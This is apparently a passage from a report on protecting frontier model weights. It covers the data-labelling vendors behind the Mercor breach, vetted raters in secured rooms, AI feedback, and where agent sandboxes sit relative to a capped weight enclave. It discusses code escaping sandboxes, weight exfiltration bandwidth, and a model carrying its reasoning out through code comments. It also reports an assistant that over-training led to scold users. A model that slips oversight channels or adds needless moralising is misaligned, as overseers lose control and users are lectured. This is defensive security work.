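Live rating was already used in the work by Bai and colleagues, where raters held open-ended conversations with the model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. A conversation can uncover faults that a fixed list of prompts misses, such as the model contradicting itself or giving in when the user pushes back. Raters can also follow up immediately when they notice something odd.

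Live rating is harder to contain than rating outputs from a finished file. Staff can review a file before release, but they can't review every reply in a conversation without making the rater wait, so the checks have to be automatic. Raters also choose what to ask, so a dishonest one could spend a session probing the model's abilities or collecting answers to train an imitation, and much of that would look like ordinary work. The developer can limit the number of messages in each session, watch for unusual patterns and divide sensitive subjects among several raters.

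Live traffic also comes in peaks. If 1,000 raters are online together and each receives two 500-token replies every two minutes, the session requires about 0.27 megabits per second, roughly half the one-year cap in the illustrative example. If the interface sent each token separately in a 200-byte wrapper, the same session would need more than 13 megabits per second. The interface would therefore have to send each reply whole, and raters would not see the text appear as the model writes it.

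The SL5 draft's air gap rules out live rating by outsiders, but a developer could run the conversation in batches. Raters would write their messages during the day, the model would reply overnight, and the raters would continue in the morning. Conversations in Meta's Llama 2 data averaged about four turns, so a typical one would take most of a working week. This would be adequate for testing how a model handles a long discussion, though raters would lose track of the conversation between turns. It would be useless for judging a voice assistant or anything else that depends on timing.

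### The vendors and their workers

Most of the people who read the outputs are contractors, not employees of the developer or the vendor. Surge AI, one of the largest American vendors, took in about $1.2 billion in 2024 and had only 110 employees in 2025. Mercor was managing about 30,000 contractors in October 2025. Many contractors work remotely. A vendor can control what they download from its platform, but it can't easily stop someone at home from photographing the screen.

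When a vendor subcontracts, people the developer doesn't know about may handle its data. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), on the Chinese data market, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many layers of subcontractors that the final price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Workers labelled the first 5 per cent carefully and padded out the rest. The article also reports stolen data and experts who lend their names to work they haven't done. Conditions at American vendors may be better, but whenever a vendor subcontracts, the developer's data may end up several layers down, at a company with which the developer has no contract.

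The large vendors also work for competing developers. Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A breach at one vendor can therefore expose several developers at once, and a change of ownership can do similar harm without a breach. When Meta invested in the vendor Scale AI in 2025, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using it. In *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Buteau attributes this to rivals' fear that their technical and strategic information would leak, and calls neutrality "part of the product".

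### Scale AI's open documents

Later in June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. The documents included a set of 700 conversation prompts for an xAI project and manuals, which Google had marked confidential, for improving the chatbot then called Bard. Others contained contractors' email addresses and notes on their performance.

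Business Insider found no sign that anyone had used the open links to steal data, and the documents did not contain model weights. Scale said it would investigate and switched off public sharing. An attacker would not have had to defeat any security to read the documents, because the company had shared its instructions in a way that was convenient for a large and changing workforce. A competitor would have wanted to read those instructions.

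### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM dated the two malicious releases to 24 March. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March and reports that the releases were available for about 40 minutes.

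Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" the attack had affected, and hired outside investigators. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted that Mercor was the first victim to say so publicly. Much of the other information circulating about the breach comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have Mercor's data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor did not answer specific questions about that claim.

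| Type of data | What is known |
|---|---|
| Mercor's internal data | Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and support tickets |
| Total amount | Lapsus$ claimed up to 4 terabytes; The Record reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes |
| Contractors' personal data | A lawsuit alleges a risk of identity theft for more than 40,000 people |
| Customers' datasets and project details | Unconfirmed reports say the breach may have exposed them |
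| Model weights | None of the reports mentions them |

The Record published its lower figure while covering Mercor's confirmation. The Next Web reports the 4-terabyte figure as fact, but its breakdown comes from court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These already account for the full 4 terabytes, so customers' training data would have to be a small part of the total or be contained in the code or the database.

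That is little comfort to the customers, because a week of ratings or the manual for a whole project would take up very little space. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have revealed how developers select data, instruct labellers and plan their training. Kannegieter is more careful in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an essay published soon afterwards, and says nobody outside knows how much of this was in the stolen files.

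Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the data, when Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files did contain a good share of the finished work, a buyer would have got it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. Mercor still raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the attack.

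An enclave at OpenAI or Meta would have made no difference here. The customers had deliberately sent their data to Mercor, and the data's safety then depended on Mercor's security and on every piece of software Mercor installed.

### Vendors that also sell to Chinese developers

Information can also reach a competitor through ordinary sales. In 2026, Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk each investigated American vendors' business with Chinese AI companies, and EconoTimes summarised both investigations. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The figure came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is a rough estimate at best. If it is right, the six together spend about half of what Hovde estimates for a single leading American developer.

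ChinaTalk named nine vendors in November, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, though the evidence varied by vendor. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold environments to Alibaba for training models in software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge AI had sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments had played a major role in improving two of the developers' models.

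This trade seems to have grown quickly, or else earlier researchers missed it. Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) found in *Global data empires* that China and the United States relied largely on separate annotation industries. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor now plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an older labelling company, also serves Chinese developers.

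None of this shows that a vendor passed one customer's outputs to another. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian news report by Куликова, describes how the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor's Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics have a commercial interest, since Micro1 competes with Mercor and Scale AI is another vendor in the same market.

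A vendor is more likely to leak what it learns from a developer's requests than the task files themselves. ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standard datasets offered to several buyers. Suppose a developer asks for 500 tasks on a kind of financial analysis that its model does badly. The vendor learns that the skill matters and how to test for it, and its experts get better at writing such tasks. It can then sell a similar set to someone else without copying any files. A contract can forbid resale of the tasks, but it is much harder to stop a vendor from using what it has learned about what developers want.

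### Protecting plans as well as outputs

Outside rating mainly leaks outputs, instructions and research plans, which are all too small for a bandwidth limit to protect. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, is a more useful guide to this kind of loss than RAND's work on weights. It estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns a good method early can therefore save a lot of money.

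RAND lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain such knowledge. Participating experts rated human spying and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels, including amateurs. A rating vendor offers many opportunities for both, since an attacker could apply for a job as a rater, pay a current rater, or befriend a project manager.

The report's central recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. A developer could split a project among vendors, give raters only the rules for the items in front of them, and mix in decoy prompts unrelated to its real priorities. However, raters who don't know the purpose of a task may judge it badly, and the developer has to pay for ratings of the decoys too. Using more vendors limits how much any one of them can lose, but raises the chance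 that at least one will be breached.

RAND allows different levels of protection for weights and for insights. A developer could defend its weights against a capable state and still decide that ordinary good practice is enough for its rating manuals, in which case outside vendors could rate outputs in batches. This would be much harder under RAND's top two levels for insights, which could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication. Thousands of contractors working from home can't meet those conditions, so a developer that wants that much protection has to use cleared raters in its own secured offices or rely more on AI feedback.

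## Bringing raters inside or replacing them with models

A developer that doesn't want vendors to read a protected model's answers can bring vetted raters into its secured rooms, or show outside raters a weaker model's answers instead. It can also have a model rate the answers inside the enclave, with or without a small sample of human ratings to correct the model's ratings.

### Vetted raters in secured rooms

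The natural place for a rating room is the surrounding secured network, since the answers would use only about 2 per cent of the enclave's cap and no vendor would hold them. Raters could also talk to the model live again, because the conversation wouldn't cross the air gap. Putting the room inside the enclave would free that 2 per cent but bring hundreds of people close to the weights.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires every terminal on the secured network to be in a "Red Zone", a shielded area with interlocking entrance doors and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones there, so raters couldn't try out a voice assistant without an exemption.

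The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and for the top two levels the developer also interviews applicants and their references. The developer repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for the highest level. Only people at that level, which covers custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and one of them must escort anyone else at all times.

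Raters never handle the weights, so most would presumably have a lower clearance level and need escorts. The draft doesn't specify how many people one escort can watch. Clearing every rater to the top level would remove the need for escorts, but it would also let hundreds more people enter Red Zones unescorted.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed similar rooms for outside auditors, who need access to a model's weights to test it thoroughly. They cite a January 2024 leak in which an employee of a partner company apparently released a model belonging to the French developer Mistral. In a secure room, an auditor can work freely but can't leave with a drive or a phone. A rater in such a room might remember one interesting answer, but not the many thousands needed to train another model to imitate the original.

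They also suggest a milder option, a locked-down laptop with no USB port or printer connection. This would suit raters, since they only need to read text and record a choice. The SL5 draft wouldn't allow these laptops to be used at home, but a developer with a capped enclave and no outer air gap could allow it.

### How many raters it would take

The number of raters depends on how fast they work:

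raters needed = comparisons per week / (comparisons per rater-hour × hours each rater works per week)

The illustrative example's rate of 100,000 comparisons a week is close to the average for Meta's *Llama 2* project, which collected 1.4 million in 14 weekly batches.

Two recent studies timed their raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of 500-word stories on six qualities, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers to a difficult question.

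| Time per comparison | Comparisons per rater-hour | Rater-hours per week | Raters, at 30 hours a week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 seconds | 33 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 419 seconds | 8.6 | 11,600 | 390 |

If three people rate every pair, these numbers triple. With one escort for every ten raters, the slower estimate also requires 39 escorts when all the raters are working. Secured rooms may also slow people down. Volkov and colleagues leave open whether an auditor's productivity would fall by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten.

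A frontier developer could afford this. At $100 an hour, including overheads but not the building, 390 raters would cost about $60 million a year, while Hovde estimates that each leading American developer spends roughly $1 billion on annotation. Finding and vetting hundreds of suitable people would probably be harder than paying them.

A developer can also get more training pairs from each rater. In the text-spans study, raters also marked the passages they liked and disliked in each answer, and a model rewrote the disliked ones. Each rewrite produced another training pair, with the new version as the better answer. This took 9 per cent longer than a simple comparison and produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. At that rate, about 40 raters could produce 100,000 pairs a week, and a tenth as much text would leave the enclave as with simple comparisons. But ten pairs from the same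 two answers are less varied than ten separate comparisons, so they probably teach the model less.

### Who the vetting would exclude

Losing variety among its raters would probably hurt the developer more than the expense of vetting them. From the third sensitivity level up, the draft restricts second jobs and requires staff to report foreign contacts. A surgeon who rates medical answers two evenings a week already has another job, and a native speaker of a rare language is likely to have family abroad. Covering 40 languages with three raters each would take 120 people, many of whom would have too little work to justify the vetting.

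Thiergart and colleagues list screening non-US citizens as an open question and doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest attackers. According to Just Security, a June 2026 presidential memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways US agencies could support AI companies. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Such a rule would exclude many of the people best able to judge answers in other languages.

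The reward model would learn the preferences of the raters who remained. A few hundred people who live near one office and are willing to give up their phones all day may agree with one another more than the model's users would, and that agreement could be mistaken for a sign of better data.

Raters would also lose the tools they usually use to check facts. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, raters could use a search engine and other companies' models. Inside the air gap, they would need a stored reference library and one of the developer's own models instead. The project also had models check factual pairs in advance so that raters didn't have to query one. A developer could do the same inside its secured network.

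### Showing outside raters a weaker model

Developers can also keep using vendors but show their raters answers from a model that needs less protection, such as one the developer has already released. The labels come in through the staging area, and the developer uses them to train a reward model for the protected model. The protected model's answers never leave the enclave, and the loop uses none of the outbound budget. Developers also keep all the languages and specialists of their existing workforce.

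The vendor still receives the prompts and the rating manual, so this does little to hide the developer's plans. A thief could still steal the finished labels, although these labels would describe a model that anyone can already use.

There is some indirect evidence that labels on another model's answers are useful. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on preference data that included none of those models' own answers, and the models still improved. Meta also had raters compare answers from a pool of models for the image abilities described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta updated that pool every week, though, which suggests that it wanted the answers to keep up with its latest models.

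A protected model is different because it is better than the one the raters see. If both answers a rater compares contain a mistake that the protected model wouldn't make, the label is of little use for improving the protected model. The reward model must then score answers unlike any it was trained on. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call a reward model "stale" when ordinary training causes a milder version of this problem.

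Responses from a weaker model are also easier for raters to tell apart, but comparing them may not help the developer of a strong model, who needs to know about fine differences. As Llama 2 improved, the share of response pairs that raters found almost equally good rose dramatically.

This approach therefore works best for preferences that depend little on ability, such as tone, length, formatting and when to refuse a request. It works less well for long proofs or agentic work that the weaker model can't do at all. A company that frequently releases new models will have a fairly recent one to show raters. But the company that Thiergart and colleagues consider may keep its best models for internal research, so the gap between the model raters see and the one being trained could become very large.

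### Constitutional AI and the first comparisons

AI feedback lets the developer label the protected model's own answers without sending them anywhere. Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in 2022 to train a model to avoid harmful answers. As Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, explain, they replaced human judgments of harm with a "constitution" of 16 short written principles. The training had two stages:

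1. A model that already followed instructions answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A second model read them along with a principle and judged which was better. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and used it for reinforcement learning.

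In the second stage, the AI judge (a model that compares or scores answers) produced 182,831 labels. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels about harm. But too much training led the assistant to scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The judge became overconfident when it reasoned before choosing, so the researchers limited its stated probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

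Lee and colleagues then compared AI and human feedback using Google's PaLM 2 models. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained with AI feedback to one with only supervised fine-tuning 71 per cent of the time, and they preferred the model trained with human feedback to the same baseline 73 per cent of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, 88 per cent of answers were harmless after AI feedback and 76 per cent after human feedback.

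They also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The judge was a small model, the same size as the one being trained, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the fine-tuned model's 74 per cent of the time. This version suits an enclave well, because the judge always scores the current model's answers and nobody has to collect new labels as the model changes.

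### What recent tests of AI judges found

Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, while having models write and label a conversation costs one or two cents. At those prices, the 100,000 weekly comparisons in the illustrative example would cost $130,000 a week with people and $1,000 to $2,000 with models.

A 32-billion-parameter judge produced the AI labels by comparing each pair of answers 32 times and taking the majority verdict. The team randomised the order of the answers because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. It then trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human or AI data, spending the same amount on each. AI data did at least as well as human data at every budget from $100 to $1,000.

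However, the AI data stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars' worth, while human data kept improving the models. With $13,000 of human comparisons on helpfulness, two of the three models beat their best results with AI data. On summaries, human data never matched AI data. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, beat reference summaries 59 per cent of the time with human data and 72 per cent with AI data.

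A frontier developer should care more about the plateau than the price, because it can easily afford either kind of label. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of their AI data caused the plateau, since one small model wrote all the answers and one judge labelled them. A better judge might raise the plateau.

The win rates also have a weakness, because another AI judge decided them. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. With so few comparisons, these figures could easily be off by ten points, so they show that the judge was reasonable but not that it was as good as a person.

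Lambert calls human data "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". Noise is easier to fix than bias. If each rater is right 75 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 90 per cent. Asking one AI judge 32 times averages out its random mistakes but not a consistent preference for, say, longer answers, and reinforcement learning would train the model to write longer answers.

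Lambert reports that models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. This bias is a particular problem in an enclave, where the most capable judge available is likely to be the protected model or a closely related model. The air gap prevents the developer from consulting a competitor's model over the internet. The developer could bring in another company's open-weight model, but it would need screening first and would probably be a weaker judge.

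### Rubrics

With a rubric, the developer gives the judge a list of criteria for the particular prompt instead of asking which answer is better. Lambert's example is a request for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, with a description of its history. It also includes looser criteria, such as language that makes the reader curious.

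Criteria can carry different weights, including negative ones for common mistakes. Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 5, 3 and 1 points and a mistake worth −2. An answer that meets the first two criteria and makes the mistake gets 6 points out of 9, or a reward of 0.67.

Outside experts can write rubrics without seeing the protected model's answers, so rubric-based training suits an enclave. According to Lambert, it has meaningfully improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

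But models often write the rubrics too, because every prompt needs its own. A rubric also covers only the faults its writer thought of. A model could name five suitable artefacts but invent the history of one, and the judge would miss the invention unless the rubric required a fact check and the judge had the means to do it. Criteria such as "conveys a sense of intrigue" still depend on the judge's taste.

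### Using a few people to correct AI feedback

A developer can reduce these biases by having people check a small share of the labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find the labels that most need checking:

1. An AI judge labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The program subtracts the score of the answer the judge rejected from the score of the one it chose.
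3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern in the data. A difference near or below zero means that the reward model found no clear reason for the label or disagrees with it.
4. People label pairs with low differences. Where the reward model contradicts the judge very strongly, the program simply reverses the label.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, then repeats the process. The human labels appear several times in the data so that they count for more.

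When people labelled 6 per cent of the pairs in a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7 per cent for the AI judge to 89.6 per cent for the reward model. On summaries, labelling 7 per cent raised agreement from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. These numbers are surprisingly high, since Banerjee and colleagues cite only 63 per cent agreement between annotators on the helpfulness part of the same conversation data. The human labels in this test may have been more consistent than those in an ordinary batch.

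Xu and colleagues also trained language models on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred these models' answers to those of a model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

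For conversations, the choice of which pairs to send to people made most of the difference. This may explain why other attempts to mix human and AI labels have failed. Lee and colleagues found that adding AI feedback to human feedback brought no improvement, and the mixtures Banerjee and colleagues tried generally did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Neither team sent people the pairs the AI was most likely to have mislabeled.

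A small set of human labels, used without AI labels, can also make a model worse. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, training on 230 human comparisons of summaries cut Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate from 41 to 20 per cent. The win rate took about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

In the illustrative example, labelling 7 per cent of the pairs by hand would mean 7,000 comparisons a week instead of 100,000. The text leaving the enclave would fall from 800 megabytes to 56, and the developer would need between 7 and 27 raters instead of 100 to 390. A secured room for 27 people is much more realistic than one for 390. Xu and colleagues recommend splitting the human work into only about two batches, so the raters' answers would rarely have to cross the boundary.

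The selected pairs are more sensitive than average, because together they show where the judge fails and what the developer finds hard to measure. They may also take longer to rate. For both reasons, a developer should prefer its own vetted staff for this work, even if it uses vendors for other ratings.

Selecting pairs by disagreement misses errors that the judge and the reward model share. If the judge always favours longer answers, for example, the reward model learns to do the same. The developer therefore also needs people to label some randomly chosen pairs. Labelling 1,000 a week would show how often the judge and the raters disagree, to within about three percentage points, and would add only 8 megabytes to the outgoing traffic.

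The developer can use the random sample to correct overall results:

corrected rate = AI rate on all pairs + (human rate − AI rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge prefers a new version of the model in 60 per cent of all pairs. On the sample, the judge prefers it in 61 per cent of pairs and people in 55 per cent. Subtracting this 6-point difference gives a corrected rate of 54 per cent, so the new version is only slightly better than the old one. The subtraction corrects the average but doesn't show which labels are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work on the harder problem of recovering human preferences from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones.

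### Moving the human work to an earlier stage

AI feedback arguably still relies on people's earlier work instead of replacing them, and the history of constitutional AI supports this. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used no human labels for harm, but they did use 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They also started with a model that earlier human feedback had taught to follow instructions, and people had written 42,496 of the prompts. When Xu and colleagues used no new human labels, the reward model's agreement with human preferences on conversations rose only from 75.0 to 75.7 per cent after five rounds.

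The timing of the human work matters a great deal for security, though, because a developer can collect labels while its models are still ordinary commercial products, then bring them into the enclave before training a more sensitive model. At the rate in the illustrative example, a year of rating would produce 5.2 million comparisons, or about 42 gigabytes of data, all of it moving into the enclave. The helpfulness labels for constitutional AI would have taken less than ten days to collect at that rate.

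A judge trained on old examples works for preferences that change slowly. People will probably still want clear and polite answers next year, and the judge can recognise those qualities in a new model's writing. The developer has to choose the data carefully, since Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human dataset did much worse than another even after cleaning.

Collecting labels in advance doesn't work for abilities that nobody has seen yet. Raters can't compare research plans better than any existing model can produce, or label a form of cheating that no agent has tried. The developer also has to know when a model is about to become sensitive. The SL5 draft applies to models that pass capability thresholds chosen by the developer, and a model could pass one during training, before the labels are ready.

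AI feedback depends on human judgment, but most of that judgment can come from people who never see the protected model. A vetted team could do the smaller amount of remaining work, which concerns new behaviour.

### Judgments that still need people

People still have to decide what the model should do. Even with only sixteen principles, somebody has to choose them, settle conflicts between them and notice when they produce bad results. The researchers had to read the constitutional AI model's answers to discover that it had begun scolding users, and they then rewrote some of the principles.

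People also have to check the AI judge. A second AI judge can catch some mistakes, but two judges trained on similar data may share a bias that only a comparison with human ratings would reveal. The developer needs to repeat this comparison as the model changes, because the judge may not be reliable on the changed model's answers.

It is less clear how much human feedback a developer needs for a model's personality and style. Lambert writes that human data hasn't been fully replaced and that companies often regard it as a major advantage. But nobody has published a study of whether human data gives finer control than feedback from models over a model's character or its behavior in a real product. A developer planning an enclave would have to run that comparison itself, ideally on a model it can still show to outside raters.

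Expert knowledge may matter less than it used to, because in technical subjects a protected model may already judge correctness better than the specialists a developer could hire and vet. Specialists can still judge whether a correct answer would be useful in their work, for example whether a doctor would have time to read it during an appointment. That takes a few people with current experience of the job, which is hard to maintain under rules that restrict outside employment.

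## Running tool sandboxes next to the model

A developer can replace most human raters with a model, but it still needs a computer to run an agent's code and find out whether it works. The model that wrote the code is in the weight enclave, and the code is untested and possibly harmful, so the developer has to decide how close to the weights the code may run.

### One coding task from start to finish

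Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an open-source library that reads dates. Beforehand, the developer packs the library, the other software it depends on and a small operating system into an image, a file from which a machine can start any number of identical sandboxes. Each attempt then goes like this:

1. A machine loads the image and starts a sandbox, and the model receives the bug report.
2. The model writes an action, such as a command that searches the library for a function's name.
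3. A controller program picks the command out of the model's text and sends it to the sandbox, which runs it.
4. The sandbox returns whatever the command printed, and the controller adds this to the text the model reads next.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. The model might open three files, edit one, run the library's tests, see one fail and edit the file again.
6. When the model stops or reaches a limit, a scoring program runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The score might be 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
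7. The machine deletes the sandbox. The next attempt starts from the original image, so it can't benefit from anything this one left behind.
8. Once every attempt in the batch has a score, the training system updates the weights, and the next batch uses the new version.

Three groups of machines do this work. The trainer calculates the updates, the inference servers run the model to produce actions, and the sandbox machines run the commands. The trainer and the inference servers use AI chips and hold the weights, while the sandbox machines use ordinary processors and never need the weights.

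The table shows what passes between them in each step of the illustrative agentic run, assuming that the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each command and that results average 1,000 tokens.

| From | To | What passes | Amount per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Inference servers | The new weights | 2 TB |
| Inference servers | Trainer | The model's text, with the probability of each token | About 7 GB |
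| Inference servers | Sandbox machines | Commands, without the reasoning | 0.33 GB |
| Sandbox machines | Inference servers | Results | About 1.6 GB |
| Sandbox machines | Trainer | 8,192 scores | Under 100 KB |

If a step takes ten minutes, sending out the new weights requires an average of 27 gigabits per second, more than 50,000 times the one-year cap, so the trainer and the inference servers have to share an enclave. Because enclaves can't be connected directly, Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning could be spread over several sites by exchanging updates once a day on physical media. At ten minutes a step, each site would take 144 steps on its own between exchanges.

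The sandbox machines are the only group that a developer can easily put somewhere else.

### How much hardware the sandboxes need

Large training runs need thousands of sandboxes at once. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot, 2025) described a system that supports more than 10,000. *DeepSWE* (2025), a smaller open project by Agentica and Together AI, used 512 containers for each training step, one per attempt, with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. The illustrative run uses 8,192 sandboxes, which is closer to Moonshot's scale.

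A sandbox can start very quickly. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reported that Amazon's software for small virtual machines, or microVMs, could start one in about 125 milliseconds. Fetching the image usually takes longer. A 2-gigabyte image takes 16 seconds to arrive at one gigabit per second, and if the 8,192 rollouts are 16 attempts at each of 512 tasks, each with its own image, one step needs about a terabyte of images. The developer therefore needs to store images close to the sandbox machines and keep the most common ones on those machines' disks.

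If each sandbox gets two processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, the run needs about 16,400 cores and 33 terabytes of memory. About 85 large servers with 192 cores each would provide this and fit in a few racks. That is little equipment compared with a cluster of AI chips, so space is unlikely to determine where the sandboxes run.

The share of a rollout's time spent in the sandbox varies a lot. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 4 seconds to write a 200-token command. If each command then runs for 2 seconds, 50 actions take five minutes. A three-minute test suite at the end brings the total to eight minutes, 58 per cent of it in the sandbox. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each command, writing takes 37 minutes and the sandbox's share falls to 11 per cent.

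*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) reports that tools running on CPUs took up to 90.6 per cent of the total time in the agent systems it measured. Those systems were answering requests rather than being trained, but the same delays would occur in a training rollout.

Distance adds little delay by comparison. A message takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which adds up to half a second over 50 actions. A developer can therefore choose where to put the sandboxes based mainly on security and bandwidth.

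### Three places to put them

Commands run inside the weight enclave would use none of the outbound budget. But enclaves may run only approved code that the developer has tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues want tests suited to an attack by a state, and they forbid interactive coding environments there, so even a trusted engineer couldn't type in and run a few lines of code.

A developer could try to satisfy the rule by testing and signing the sandbox software, then treating the model's commands as data that the software processes. This would technically comply with the rule but defeat its purpose, because a sandbox runs whatever program it receives. A program that escaped the sandbox would also be on the same internal network as the weights.

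The SL5 draft puts experiments written by a protected model in the secured network surrounding the enclave. Code can run there without full human review, so that researchers can still try things quickly. The experiments run in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. A program that escaped its machine might reach research code or other models' outputs, but it would still have to break into the enclave to get the weights.

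A commercial cloud is the most convenient place to run the sandboxes, since the developer can rent thousands of them for an hour and then stop paying. But the cloud provider would receive every command that an unreleased model wrote, as well as a copy of the developer's own software if the tasks came from it.

| | Weight enclave | Surrounding secured network | Commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
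| Commands count against the cap | No | Yes | Yes |
| What an escaped program would be closest to | The weights | Research code and other outputs | The provider's systems and the internet |
| Who else might read the commands | Nobody outside the enclave | Staff of the secured network | The provider, or anyone who breaks into it |
| Fits the SL5 draft | No | Yes | No |

A cloud is still useful for work that doesn't involve the protected model. For example, a developer could use a released model there to check that new tasks run properly before importing them.

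### The busiest loop crosses the capped boundary

To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave include systems that exchange a lot of data with the model. Tool sandboxes fit that description better than almost anything else, but the draft's rule about approved code excludes them.

The paper discusses automated research, where the conflict is much milder. A research experiment might be one 5,000-token program that runs for an hour. Sending out a thousand such programs a day would total 20 megabytes. The illustrative training run sends out about 47 gigabytes a day, over 2,000 times as much.

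Raising the cap to match the traffic would weaken it badly. At 4.4 megabits per second, the run's average, an attacker who could use the whole connection would need 42 days to send out 2 terabytes of weights, or less than three days if they first compressed the weights 16-fold. The cap would also have to be higher than the average to allow for bursts. The developer is better off reducing the traffic that has to cross the enclave boundary.

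The obvious way to reduce outbound traffic is to keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave, which the 4.4-megabit figure already assumes. This requires the controller to run in the enclave and separate each command from the surrounding text. The controller is a short program that rarely changes, so testing and signing it is realistic. It should also limit the length of each command, because a model could otherwise end up writing long explanations in code comments, which would carry its reasoning out of the enclave.

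The format of edits also affects how many tokens a rollout produces. Rewriting a 500-line file to change one line might take 5,000 tokens, while a patch, which gives only the changed lines and their position, might take 100. If five of a rollout's 50 actions rewrote whole files of that length, its output would rise from 10,000 tokens to 34,000. Requiring patches has little downside, provided that the tools the model will use after training also accept them.

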